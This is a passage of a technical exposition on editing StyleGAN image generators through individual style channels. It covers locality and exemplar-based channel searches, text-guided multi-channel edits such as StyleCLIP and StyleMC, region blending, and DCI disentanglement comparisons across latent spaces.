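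The value 2 also corrects for chance. If $m$ cells were chosen at random from a grid of $N$ cells, an average of $m^2/N$ would fall within a region of $m$ cells. Dividing by $m^2$ gives $1/N$ for a region of any size. If the mouth covers 20 of the 1,024 cells and contains 12 of a channel's 20 strongest, the coefficient is $12/400 = 0.03$, about 31 times the chance value. If the hair covers 200 cells and contains 120 of the 200 strongest, the overlap is also 60%, but the coefficient is only 0.003, about three times the chance value.

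The search repeats this for 1,000 random images and records the region with the highest coefficient in each. A channel counts as locally active if the same region has the highest coefficient in most of the images and at least twice as often as any other region. For example, if that region is the mouth in 600 images, the channel qualifies only if no other region has the highest coefficient in more than 300.

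These gradient maps are closer to causal evidence than the IoU scores of Bau and colleagues, which measure how much a unit's activity overlaps with an object. The gradient describes how the image changes when the channel changes, but only for very small changes, and a visible edit needs a larger one.

The threshold always keeps as many cells as the region has, even if the gradient is almost as large elsewhere. A channel that changed the mouth strongly and the rest of the face 90% as strongly could therefore still match the mouth perfectly. "Locally active" means only that a channel's strongest effect is consistently in one region. Checking whether the channel leaves other regions unchanged requires looking at edited images.

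### Locally active channels in faces, bedrooms and cars

Wu and colleagues ran the overlap search on three StyleGAN2 generators, which have slightly different numbers of channels because their images differ in size.

| | Faces | Bedrooms | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style channels in the main convolutions | 6048 | 5376 | 5952 |
| Locally active channels | 1871 | 421 | 913 |
| Share locally active | 30.9% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
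| Most common regions, as shares of the locally active channels | clothes 35.0%, hair 21.1%, ears 10.3% | bed 28.0%, paintings 27.8%, floor 22.0% | windows 33.1%, wheels 27.3%, trees 20.6% |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers, like GAN Dissection's object and part units, with very few in the early or late ones.

The lower shares for bedrooms and cars don't necessarily mean that those generators are more entangled. A channel that controls an object found in fewer than half of the images can't satisfy the majority rule, however precisely it does so. Nearly every portrait has hair and a mouth, while the contents of a bedroom vary more.

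None of the 3040 channels in the colour layers had a localized effect. When the researchers perturbed these channels together, those at the lowest resolutions mainly recoloured the centre of the object, those at middle resolutions the whole object, and those at the highest resolutions the whole image.

This result is a clue to how other channels produce local effects. Karras and colleagues left the rescaling step out of the colour layers, so raising a style in one of these layers adds a fixed tint wherever the channel is active, in proportion to its activity. A channel active mainly in the hair would tint mainly the hair, but no colour-layer channel did this consistently. For example, channel 81 of layer 8 controls earrings, but the style for channel 81 of layer 7, a colour layer, scales the same feature map and has no localized effect. The later convolutions therefore probably help confine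 the change to the ears.

### Judging the local channels by eye

A locally active channel may have no effect that a person could name. Wu and colleagues inspected the 20 channels with the highest overlap in each of nine face regions and judged for themselves which were meaningful. They judged 37 of the 45 channels ranked in the top five for their region to be meaningful, but only 41 of the 90 ranked from 11th to 20th. Eyebrows had the most meaningful channels, with 19 out of 20, and eyes and ears had the fewest, with six each.

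The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Some of the accepted channels may have the same effect, such as changing the size of the lips. The falling success rate suggests that many of the 1871 local channels have no clear meaning. Clothes account for about 655 of them, and the researchers inspected 20 of those.

In the successful examples, each channel controls a very specific feature. Separate channels control the ear's visibility, its shape and whether it has an earring. For cars, one channel changes the hubcaps and another changes the headlights. A channel in the bedroom generator adds or removes pillows. Wu and colleagues also varied two channels in the same image, such as those controlling the amount of hair and its greyness. Each channel had much the same visible effect at different settings of the other.

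Single-channel controls have also been found outside human portraits and LSUN scenes. In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) trained StyleGAN2 on Japanese and rhesus macaques and manually identified single channels for mouth opening, eye direction, eye size and the shape of the top of the head. Most of their photographs showed neutral faces, so they added training images in which the same animals took on expressions from computer-generated videos. They also weighted errors around the eyes more heavily in training. Both choices may have helped the generator separate these movements from the animal's identity.

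### Ranking channels by a few examples

The exemplar ranking starts from images that share an attribute and looks for styles that are unusual in all of them. Let $\mu^p$ and $\sigma^p$ be the mean and standard deviation of each style over a large population of generated images. For an example with style vector $s^e$, the normalized deviation is

$$\delta^e = \frac{s^e - \mu^p}{\sigma^p}$$

with the division done separately for each channel. If $\mu^e_u$ and $\sigma^e_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\delta^e_u$ over the examples, the score of channel $u$ is

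$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

A channel scores high if the examples deviate from the population in the same direction and by similar amounts. Take four grey-haired faces and two channels, each with a population mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

| | Styles in the four faces | Normalized deviations | Mean | Standard deviation | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 1.6, 1.8, 1.7, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.6, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 9.9 |
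| Channel B | 1.0, 2.5, 1.5, 3.0 | 0, 3, 1, 4 | 2.0 | 1.58 | 1.3 |

Channel B deviates more on average, but channel A ranks far higher because its deviation hardly varies from face to face.

The ranking requires no negative examples, whereas InterFaceGAN does. Wu and colleagues point out that good negative examples can be hard to collect, since those for blond hair, for example, should include every other hair colour.

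The score, like InterFaceGAN's boundary, comes only from observation. Grey-haired people tend to be older, so a channel that controls wrinkles may also deviate consistently in the grey-haired examples without affecting hair colour. The researchers therefore used the score only to make a shortlist. For each attribute, they took 1,000 strongly positive images, ranked the 6048 channels of the main convolutions by score, and checked by hand whether any of the top 30 controlled the attribute.

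They then tested whether far fewer examples would be enough to find channels for sideburns, smiling and grey hair. They drew random sets of 10, 20 or 30 examples and counted a success when the top five channels included one that the larger search had verified. With 20 examples, the success rate exceeded 92% if the ranking considered only channels that the overlap search had assigned to the relevant region, such as the mouth for smiling. All three attributes already had a known single-channel control, so the test shows how few examples the ranking needs to find such a channel when one exists.

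### Attributes with and without a single channel

The attributes came from the 40 labels in the CelebA face dataset. Wu and colleagues removed nine that were rare in the generated faces, two that were highly subjective (including "attractive") and three that described intermediate or very common states, such as "mouth slightly open".

Of the remaining 26 attributes, they found at least one single-channel control for 16: gender, smiling, lipstick, eyeglasses, bangs, wavy hair, earrings, black hair, blond hair, grey hair, sideburns, goatee, receding hairline, suit or tie, double chin and hat. For 14 of these, the top-ranked channel worked. They found none for the other ten: young, chubby, big nose, big lips, high cheekbones, bags under the eyes, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, brown hair and straight hair.

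Some of the 16 successes share channels. Black and blond hair have the same top channel, which is possible because the score ignores the sign of the deviation. Three of the four channels for a receding hairline also control bangs. The researchers count earrings among the disentangled controls, but elsewhere mark that channel as entangled with gender.

They attribute the failures to correlations in the training photographs, where bags under the eyes are correlated with eye size, big lips with skin colour, and high cheekbones with smiling. "Young" is a clearer case, because wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses each have their own channel, so a user who wants to make someone look younger has to change several of them. This failure may be due more to the breadth of the label than to a defect in the generator.

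A failure means only that no suitable channel appeared in the top 30. The overlap search had already found channels for two of the failed attributes, arched eyebrows (channel 30 of layer 9) and bushy eyebrows (channel 325 of layer 12), and the researchers call these two misses possible failures of the exemplar ranking. Together, the two searches found controls for 18 of the 26 attributes. Brown hair may have failed because, if one channel runs from black to blond, brown-haired faces probably lie near its population mean, which would give the channel a low score.

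Many style channels can control the same attribute. Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, note that more than 300 control hair, and treat this as redundancy. Their method raises and lowers one channel's value by 20 in a set of random images and maps the difference between the two versions. It then clusters channels with similar maps, without needing a named attribute.

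To choose a varied selection, the method favours channels from clusters it has not yet used. Its diversity score for a cluster is $\log(1 + R)$, where $R$ adds up how visibly each selected channel in the cluster changes the images. Suppose two channels in one cluster have visibility scores of 5 and 4, and a channel in another cluster has a score of 3. The method picks the 5 first. Adding the 4 would then raise the total by $\log(10/6) \approx 0.51$, while adding the 3 raises it by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so the weaker but different channel comes next. (The full objective also rewards channels that resemble many others.)

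Wu and colleagues disagree that channels for the same attribute are redundant, at least for hairstyles. They found eight channels for bangs, each of which produced a different style. The difference maps of Simsar and colleagues mainly show where an image changes, so two channels that restyle the same hair differently could end up in one cluster. Similar maps are therefore weak evidence that two channels are redundant.

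### Why no step in W changes one channel alone

Let $A$ now stand for the stacked style matrices of all layers, so that $s = Aw + b$ gives all 9088 styles. Ordinary sampling produces only styles in an affine subspace of S, a flat surface of at most 512 dimensions that need not pass through the origin. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) points out that the mapping network's outputs are only part of the 512-dimensional space, so the sampled styles don't fill this subspace.

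A step $n$ in W that changed only channel $u$, by one unit, would have to satisfy

$$An = e_u$$

A latent direction $n$ that changes only channel $u$ must satisfy 9088 equations in 512 unknowns. The dot product of row $u$ with $n$ must be 1, and $n$ must be perpendicular to the other 9087 rows. If some 512 of those other rows are linearly independent, only $n = 0$ is perpendicular to all of them, and it leaves channel $u$ unchanged too. The edited code $s + \alpha e_u$ then lies outside the subspace.

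The earlier toy network, with rows (2, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 3), makes this visible. With $b = 0$, its styles are

$$s = (2w_1 + w_2,\; w_1 - w_2,\; 3w_2)$$

Every style vector $s$ that a code $w$ can produce lies on the plane $s_1 - 2s_2 - s_3 = 0$. For example, $w = (1, 1)$ gives $s = (3, 0, 3)$. Raising only the first style to 4 gives $(4, 0, 3)$, which is off the plane, so no $w$ can produce it. Only $w = (1, 1)$ gives 0 and 3 for the last two styles, and it sets the first style to 3.

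A step in W can approximate the edit, but usually not well. The closest step, in the least-squares sense, changes the styles by $Pe_u$, where $P$ is the projection onto the columns of $A$. The change in channel $u$ itself is the diagonal entry $P_{uu}$. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its rank, so if $A$ has rank 512, their average is

$$\frac{512}{9088} \approx 0.056$$

For a channel $u$ at this average, the closest step produces less than 6% of the intended change. A step long enough to change $u$ by the full amount also changes the other channels by a vector about four times as long as the change in $u$.

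This calculation concerns style values, not pixels, so a W edit could still give the same picture as a channel edit if its changes to the other channels were invisible or cancelled out. Leaving the subspace isn't always an advantage, since the generator gets little training on codes outside it. In the researchers' examples, many changes to one channel still produce realistic faces, but editing codes fitted freely in S to reproduce a photograph often produces unnatural artifacts.

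The argument doesn't apply to all of W+. Some of its separate $w$ codes control at most 512 styles each. If the matrix that maps such a code to its styles has full rank, the code can be moved in a direction that changes only one style. That direction usually involves all 512 coordinates of the code, so an edit to a single coordinate in S can require changing many coordinates in W+.

### Scaling a channel and overwriting a unit

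A style edit and a GAN Dissection edit can both act on a single channel, but a style edit scales the channel at every position, while a GAN Dissection edit sets its value at chosen positions. Suppose a channel has the values (0, 0, 2, 4) at four positions. Doubling its style gives (0, 0, 4, 8), if we ignore the rescaling step. With GAN Dissection, forcing the channel to 5 at the first position gives (5, 0, 2, 4), and ablating it at the last position instead gives (0, 0, 2, 0).

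Scaling a channel preserves its spatial pattern and cannot directly create activity where there was none. A style edit therefore suits changes to something the image already contains, such as hair colour, but it cannot place a door on a chosen wall. Overwriting a unit at chosen positions can add the door, but it replaces the channel's existing pattern there.

The same step on a style channel can also be a large change for one face and a modest one for another. Adding 5 to a style of 1 multiplies the channel by six, but adding 5 to a style of 10 multiplies it by only 1.5. Styles can differ this much, since Karras and colleagues report that they may amplify some feature maps by a factor of ten or more. By contrast, a unit forced to a value $k$ has that value in every image.

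## Combining several channels in one edit

Wu and colleagues found no single style channel that makes a face look younger, but they did find separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses. An age edit can therefore change several channels together:

$$s' = s + \alpha\,\Delta s$$

Here $\Delta s$ has one entry for every style channel. If only one entry is nonzero, this is a single-channel edit. If $\Delta s = An$, the edit is a step in W and usually changes every channel. The methods below mostly fall between these extremes, changing perhaps 20 or 100 of the 9088 channels. They differ in how they choose which channels to change and how far to move each one.

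### Scoring channels against a text prompt

In *StyleCLIP*, Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021) make this choice with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. One network converts an image into a vector, and the other converts text into a vector of the same length. After training, the vectors of an image and a fitting description point in similar directions.

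The user describes a target, such as "a sports car", and a neutral starting point, such as "a car". StyleCLIP inserts each description into a set of sentence templates ("a cropped photo of...", "a painting of...") and averages the resulting vectors for each description to reduce noise. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the text direction $\Delta t$. *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) describes the need for a neutral text as a limitation.

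The next step measures what each channel does. For 100 random style codes, Patashnik and colleagues raise and lower channel $c$ by five standard deviations, generate both images and subtract one CLIP vector from the other. This difference is $\Delta i_c$. The relevance of the channel is its average agreement with the text direction:

$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_s[\Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t]$$

This assumes that a change in an image and the matching change in its description point the same way in CLIP's space. The edit then keeps only the channels whose relevance reaches a threshold $\beta$:

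$$\Delta s_c = \begin{cases} R_c & \text{if } |R_c| \ge \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unlike the exemplar ranking of Wu and colleagues, the relevance score is causal evidence, because it comes from changing the channel and looking at the resulting image. It also covers large changes, which their gradient maps do not. But the procedure tests each channel alone, so it would miss two channels that produce an attribute only together.

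Measuring the channels takes about four hours for each generator. After that, producing an edit from any prompt takes a fraction of a second. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) reuses the channel scores to find attribute edits for diagnosing other models.

StyleCLIP applies the same $\Delta s$ to every image, which is why Patashnik and colleagues call it a global direction. They had some evidence that one direction would be enough, because the networks they had trained to compute a separate step in W+ for each photograph produced similar steps. For eight prompts, the average cosine similarity between the steps for different photographs ranged from 0.73 to 0.84.

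### Strength against side effects

Lowering $\beta$ strengthens an edit but also allows more side effects. Suppose the prompt is "an old face" and the relevances of three channels, in arbitrary units, are 0.4 for grey hair, 0.3 for wrinkles and 0.1 for skin colour. If the channels' effects add up, the edit moves the image along the text direction by $\alpha \sum R_c^2$, summed over the channels it keeps.

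| Threshold $\beta$ | Channels kept | Movement along the text direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | grey hair | $0.16\,\alpha$ |
| 0.2 | grey hair, wrinkles | $0.25\,\alpha$ |
| 0.05 | grey hair, wrinkles, skin colour | $0.26\,\alpha$ |

A weak channel adds little by itself, but there can be many weak channels. Another 100 channels with a relevance of 0.05 each would also add $0.25\,\alpha$ in total, and each might change something the user wanted to keep.

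For the prompt "grey hair", Patashnik and colleagues show that a high threshold changes only the hair colour, while a lower one also adds wrinkles and changes the shape of the face. For "a photo of a male face", a high threshold changes the facial features, and a lower one also changes hair length and facial hair.

These extra changes are more likely to come from CLIP than from the generator, which has separate channels for wrinkles and grey hair and can change one without the other. CLIP learned from web pages where grey hair and wrinkles often appear together, so a channel that only adds wrinkles can still score as relevant to "grey hair". The threshold then removes the entanglement that the scoring introduced.

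The best threshold $\beta$ depends on the attribute. Grey hair needs few channels, and a user who wants more of it can raise $\alpha$ instead of lowering $\beta$. Age needs a lower threshold because it combines several simpler attributes. In their demonstration video, Patashnik and colleagues start with the 20 most relevant channels for faces and the 100 most relevant for cars and cats, and let the user adjust from there. These numbers were chosen for convenience and are not estimates of how many channels an attribute involves.

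Side effects are also harder to define for age edits. Patashnik and colleagues describe age as a combination of grey hair, wrinkles and skin colour, while Kocasarı, Dirik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleMC*, list wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses. But when InterFaceGAN's age edit added eyeglasses, Shen and colleagues treated this as entanglement and tried to remove it. A channel-level edit at least makes the choice explicit, since a user can drop the eyeglasses channel and keep the rest.

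StyleCLIP's global directions turn tigers into lions, which mainly requires new colours and textures, but often fail to turn tigers into wolves, which also requires a different shape. Given a prompt naming a particular celebrity, they reproduced his hair colour and expression but not his identity. The networks that compute a separate step for each photograph did better on this prompt but failed to remove wrinkles, which the global direction removed cleanly.

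### Optimizing all the channels together

StyleMC skips the channel-by-channel measurements and finds $\Delta s$ by gradient descent. It starts from zero and minimizes

$$\lambda_C\, D_{\text{CLIP}}\big(G(s+\Delta s),\, t\big) + \lambda_{ID}\Big(1 - \big\langle R(G(s)),\, R(G(s+\Delta s)) \big\rangle\Big)$$

over 128 random images. $D_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the cosine distance between the image and the prompt $t$, and $R$ is here a face-recognition network. The first term rewards images that match the prompt, and the second penalizes edits that make the person harder to recognize. Because the channels change together during optimization, this search can in principle find combinations that StyleCLIP's separate tests would miss.

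The search takes about five seconds per prompt. Kocasarı and colleagues compare this with four hours for StyleCLIP, but StyleCLIP needs those four hours only once. The two times come from different graphics cards, but taken at face value, the search's total time would reach four hours after about 2,900 prompts.

StyleMC excludes the colour layers and the finest layers, but its objective doesn't limit how many of the remaining channels an edit can change. Side effects depend mostly on $\lambda_{ID}$, the weight on the identity penalty. StyleMC raises this weight for prompts such as makeup, where the edit would otherwise also make the face younger. The penalty uses a face-recognition network, which can't be relied on to detect changes to the background or clothes, so it does little to prevent them.

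To test whether several channels were necessary, Kocasarı and colleagues also searched for the best single channel. One channel was enough for blond hair, though the multi-channel edit made the blond more prominent. For a mohawk, the single-channel edit failed and added eyeglasses instead. The single-channel search also differed in using a neutral text and no identity penalty. Even so, a mohawk, like age, seems to need several channels.

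### Large changes and relevant changes

SeFa also finds a direction that changes many style channels, but it maximizes the total size of the change, $\lVert An \rVert$, regardless of how that change affects the image. In the earlier example with one output for smiling and one for hair colour, its top direction changed both equally. Given the prompt "smiling", StyleCLIP would treat only the smiling output as relevant and set $\Delta s$ to a multiple of $(1, 0)$, excluding the hair channel however strongly it affects the image.

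To make edits this precise, StyleCLIP and StyleMC need a text prompt describing the target change, and the result depends on how CLIP encodes that prompt. SeFa works without a prompt, so it can find changes that nobody thought to look for.

### Copying one region from another image

A target can also be a region of the image. Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, take a face and a reference face, and copy, say, the eyes of the reference. If the two faces have styles $s^S$ and $s^R$, the edited style of channel $c$ is

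$$s^G_c = s^S_c + q_c\,(s^R_c - s^S_c), \qquad 0 \le q_c \le 1$$

The channel keeps its old style when $q_c = 0$ and takes the reference's style when $q_c = 1$. The direction of the edit therefore differs for every pair of images, but the set of channels stays the same as long as the region and settings don't change.

To choose the channels, Collins and colleagues first locate the eyes. The values of all channels at each position of a feature map form a vector, and the researchers group similar vectors into clusters. In a layer with 32 by 32 positions, the clusters match parts such as eyes, noses, beds and pillows. A person labels the clusters after looking at five to ten images, so no segmentation network is needed. The score $M_{k,c}$ is the share of channel $c$'s squared activity that falls inside region $k$.

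A channel with a score of 0.8 for the eyes has 20% of its activity elsewhere, and the method counts this 0.2 towards a limit $\epsilon$. It adds channels from the highest score down until the total reaches the limit, ignoring any channel with a score of 0.1 or less. Suppose four channels have eye scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. With a limit of 0.5, the method selects the first two, which total 0.3, because the third would raise the total to 0.8. With a limit of 2, it selects the first three and still excludes the fourth. Collins and colleagues use limits of 20 to 100. Each eligible channel adds less than 0.9 to the total, so even a limit of 20 allows at least 22 channels if that many qualify.

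The budget works like StyleCLIP's threshold, but $M_{k,c}$ measures where a channel is active rather than the effect of changing it. The researchers checked the effects separately by averaging pixel differences over 50,000 edited faces. Edits to the eyes and mouth stayed very local, while edits to the nose slightly altered other parts of the face. In one bedroom, replacing the bed also changed a picture on the wall. For the same amount of change inside the region, selecting channels one at a time under a budget caused less change outside it than moving every channel in proportion to its score.

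The edited images were slightly less realistic by FID, which rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. Pasting feature values from the reference directly into the chosen positions also scored 5.4 for faces, although it left visibly misaligned noses, so FID evidently did not reflect this obvious defect. Blending styles avoids the misalignment because the generator redraws the region to fit the rest of the face. Blending can even transfer a bed between rooms seen from different angles. However, it copies the reference less faithfully, and some transferred windows did not look much like the originals.

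### Learning the blend in StyleFusion

Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleFusion*, train a network to choose $q$ for each pair of style codes. Its output blends the codes channel by channel:

$$s' = q \odot s_A + (1-q) \odot s_B$$

One part of the training objective tests the effects of the choice directly. Suppose $s_A$ should control the face and $s_B$ the hair. The procedure moves $s_A$ a tenth of the way towards a random code, generates the image again and penalizes any change in the hair. It then does the same with $s_B$, penalizing any change in the face. Unlike activity scores, this intervention tests causal effects, though only for small steps.

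A single generator needs several such networks. The first separates the face from everything else, and later ones split those parts into eyes, mouth, hair and background. Each network also receives a third code that sets the layout. Without this code, changing the background behind a car also changed the car.

StyleFusion can also clean up edits found by other methods. Let $s$ be the style code of a photograph and $s + \alpha A n$ the result of moving along a direction $n$ in W, perhaps one from InterFaceGAN. Leaving aside the layout step, using the edited code for one region and the original code for the rest gives

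$$s' = q \odot (s + \alpha A n) + (1-q) \odot s = s + \alpha\, q \odot An$$

The blend thus masks a direction that changes nearly every channel. In the earlier toy network, the direction $(1, 2)$ gave $An = (4, -1, 6)$. A mask of $(1, 0, 0)$ reduces this to $(4, 0, 0)$, which no step in W can produce. In Kafri and colleagues' examples, a smile edit no longer changed the shape of the face, and a hair-colour edit no longer changed the skin and eyes.

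A region mask can't separate two attributes of the same region, such as hair length and colour. Some entanglement between regions also remains, especially between hairstyle and identity, and unusual poses can produce artifacts.

### Separating what changes from where it changes

Style edits have no separate control over location. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs*, look for a way to control location separately, using the feature map. A feature map with 512 channels and 4 by 4 positions contains 8,192 numbers. When GANSpace applies PCA to feature maps, it treats each map's numbers as one long list, so a component can mix channels and positions freely. Tensor component analysis instead finds separate, smaller sets of components for the channels, rows and columns.

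Let $u$ be a channel component, $v$ a row component and $t$ a column component. The change to channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$ is then one of

$$\alpha u_c, \qquad \alpha v_h, \qquad \alpha t_w, \qquad \alpha u_c v_h t_w$$

A channel edit adds the same mixture of channels at every position. This preserves the differences between positions, so the edit should mainly affect what the image shows. Row and column edits add the same amount to all channels at a position, which preserves the differences between channels and should mainly affect where things are. In Progressive GAN faces, Oldfield and colleagues found channel components for hair and skin colour, and row and column components for head rotation. Edits that combined all three types changed the shape of the face and the size of the forehead.

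The separation is less strict in the finished edit, because that edit is an ordinary move in Z, which can alter any channel at any position. Oldfield and colleagues use regression to convert the desired feature-map change into a change in the latent code, as GANSpace does for BigGAN. For the combined edits in StyleGAN, they got the best results by also adding the desired feature-map change directly to the feature map.

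They re-scored edits of hair colour, head turning and nodding on 100 faces, and reported smaller side effects than with GANSpace, SeFa or Voynov and Babenko's learned directions. GANSpace's nodding direction, for example, also changed hair colour. The test was small, with one hand-picked direction for each of the three attributes, and Voynov and Babenko's directions came from a different Progressive GAN. The result supports treating channels and positions separately, but it doesn't support using single channels as controls, because a channel component usually mixes all 512 channels.

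### Sparse edits in recent work

*Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) trains networks that extract the head pose and expression from a reference photograph and convert them into changes to the style channels of a StyleGAN2 face model. The model generates 256 × 256 pixel images and has 4,928 style channels in its main convolutions.

To explain which layers should control what, the researchers calculate how much of the image a single position in each layer can influence. In a layer with 8 by 8 positions, this area is 251 pixels wide, almost the whole image. It shrinks to 59 pixels at 32 by 32 positions and to 11 at 128 by 128. Pose should therefore depend on early layers and expression on middle ones, which agrees with the style-mixing results of Karras and colleagues. After also examining how sparse the resulting edits are, He and colleagues conclude that users can stack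 several control signals in the same style space. Stacking is easiest when the edits use different channels, as pose and expression would if they depended on different layers.

Other recent work looks for sparsity in a new set of features instead of in the network's own channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *SAEdit* (2025) gives its training objective as

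$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{sparse}$$

where the first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the original values and the second penalizes using many features at once. *CASL* (2026) adds concept labels, so that particular features respond to the attributes a user wants to edit. Both concern diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, so their results can't be carried over to GAN generators without a test.

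An edit that is sparse in such a dictionary isn't necessarily sparse in channels. If one feature corresponds to the direction $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, changing that feature alone changes four channels equally. StyleCLIP would produce the same edit only if all four channels passed its threshold, and the edit would then count as four times as complex. A dictionary could also contain more features than the layer has channels, which is known as superposition, and then the features couldn't each have their own channel.

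## Measured comparisons of disentanglement and locality

Example images can make almost any editing method look precise, so Wu and colleagues also ran two quantitative tests of StyleSpace. The first measured how closely individual coordinates in each latent space match individual attributes, and the second measured how much edits changed attributes other than the target. StyleSpace did best on both. The second is better evidence about editing, because the first depends on which axes describe the space.

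### How DCI scores a set of axes

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. To compute them, researchers label many images with attributes and train a regression model to predict each attribute from the latent codes. The model also gives a number $R_{ij}$ for how much it relies on coordinate $i$ to predict attribute $j$. The usual formula turns each coordinate's importances into shares and measures how concentrated they are:

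$$p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij} \log_K p_{ij}$$

Here $K$ is the number of attributes. $D_i$ is 1 if coordinate $i$ helps to predict only one attribute, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. With two attributes, a coordinate whose importance is 90% for smiling and 10% for age scores 0.53. The disentanglement score is the average of $D_i$ over all coordinates, weighted by their total importance so that unused coordinates don't count. Completeness applies the same formula to each attribute, and is high if one coordinate has most of the importance for predicting it. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

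Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and labelled them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were present in more than 5% of faces and absent from more than 5%. For each attribute, they took the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest, then used half of these for training and half for testing.

W+ needed a separate test because codes from ordinary sampling repeat one $w$ at every layer. The researchers built W+ codes by joining 18 random $w$ codes. The resulting faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. The researchers scored S again on these faces, so the two rows for S below are not comparable with each other.

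| Faces | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| From mixed codes | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| From mixed codes | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Even in S, a typical coordinate is related to more than one attribute. If the scores follow the usual formula with 31 attributes, S's disentanglement of 0.75 is what a coordinate would get if its importance were split evenly between two or three attributes. W's 0.54 corresponds to about five attributes and Z's 0.31 to about eleven.

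Completeness depends on the size of the space because the base of its logarithm is the number of coordinates. An attribute spread evenly over four coordinates would score 0.78 in W, which has 512 coordinates, and 0.85 in S, which has 9088. This difference explains only a small part of S's lead. S's score of 0.87 corresponds to an even spread over about three coordinates, and W's 0.57 to about 15. S also has nearly 18 times as many axes as W, so more of them could match an attribute by chance, but W+ has slightly more coordinates than S and still scores lower.

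### The effect of rotating the axes

Take again the two-dimensional space in which the smile varies along one diagonal, $c_1 + c_2$, and age along the other, $c_1 - c_2$, and let the two coordinates be independent with equal variance. Each coordinate is equally important for both attributes, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0. Now describe the same codes with axes rotated by 45 degrees:

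$$u = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The smile depends only on $u$ and age only on $v$, so both scores rise to 1. The generator, its images and the edits available to a user are unchanged.

A low score for W therefore shows only that any good directions in W don't run along the coordinate axes, and methods such as InterFaceGAN and GANSpace don't require them to. In Z, a low score is expected even if excellent directions exist, because the random vector's distribution doesn't favor the axes. Z's lower informativeness is a more serious weakness because it means that attributes are harder to read from $z$, and rotation can't explain this if the regression model is linear.

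The comparison between W and S is almost entirely a comparison of their coordinate axes. Since $s = Aw + b$, the styles contain no information that $w$ lacks, and if $A$ has rank 512, they preserve all the information in $w$. The informativeness scores of 0.97 for W and 0.99 for S are consistent with this. The gap in the other two scores means that the rows of $A$ align with the classifiers' attributes better than the coordinates of $w$ do, which is a reason to look for edits in single channels.

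DCI is also purely observational. A channel that controls gender will help a regression model predict lipstick, because gender and lipstick are correlated in the generated faces, even if changing that channel does not change the lips. The correlation lowers the channel's disentanglement score without making it a worse control.

### StyleGAN3 and generators of 3D scenes

StyleGAN3 is a successor to StyleGAN2, built so that details such as hair move with the face instead of sticking to fixed pixels. It starts from a pattern of waves that the first layer's $w$ can shift and rotate. Its StyleSpace has 9,894 coordinates for 1024 by 1024 pixel images. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues, 2022) computed DCI for two StyleGAN3 generators, one trained on faces aligned to a standard position and one on unaligned faces.

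*LatentSwap3D* (Simsar, Tonioni and colleagues, 2022) did the same for three GANs that generate 3D scenes viewable from different angles. Two of them, π-GAN and MVCGAN, use layers built on sine functions. Their intermediate codes set the frequencies and phases of the sines, so this space is not StyleGAN2's StyleSpace, although the paper calls it S. The third, EG3D, uses StyleGAN's latent spaces.

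| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, aligned | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| π-GAN | Z | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
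| π-GAN | frequencies and phases | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| MVCGAN | Z | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| MVCGAN | frequencies and phases | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| EG3D | Z | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| EG3D | W | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

W scores lower in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2, and the difference between W and S is larger. This extends the StyleSpace result to a new architecture but isn't an independent replication, because all three StyleSpace authors also co-wrote the StyleGAN3 study, which gives identical scores for StyleGAN2. The classifiers were trained only on aligned faces, so before scoring the unaligned generator's faces, Alaluf and colleagues straightened them by replacing the first layer's $w$ with the average $w$. They also tried W+ but considered its scores unreliable because mixed codes gave such unnatural images.

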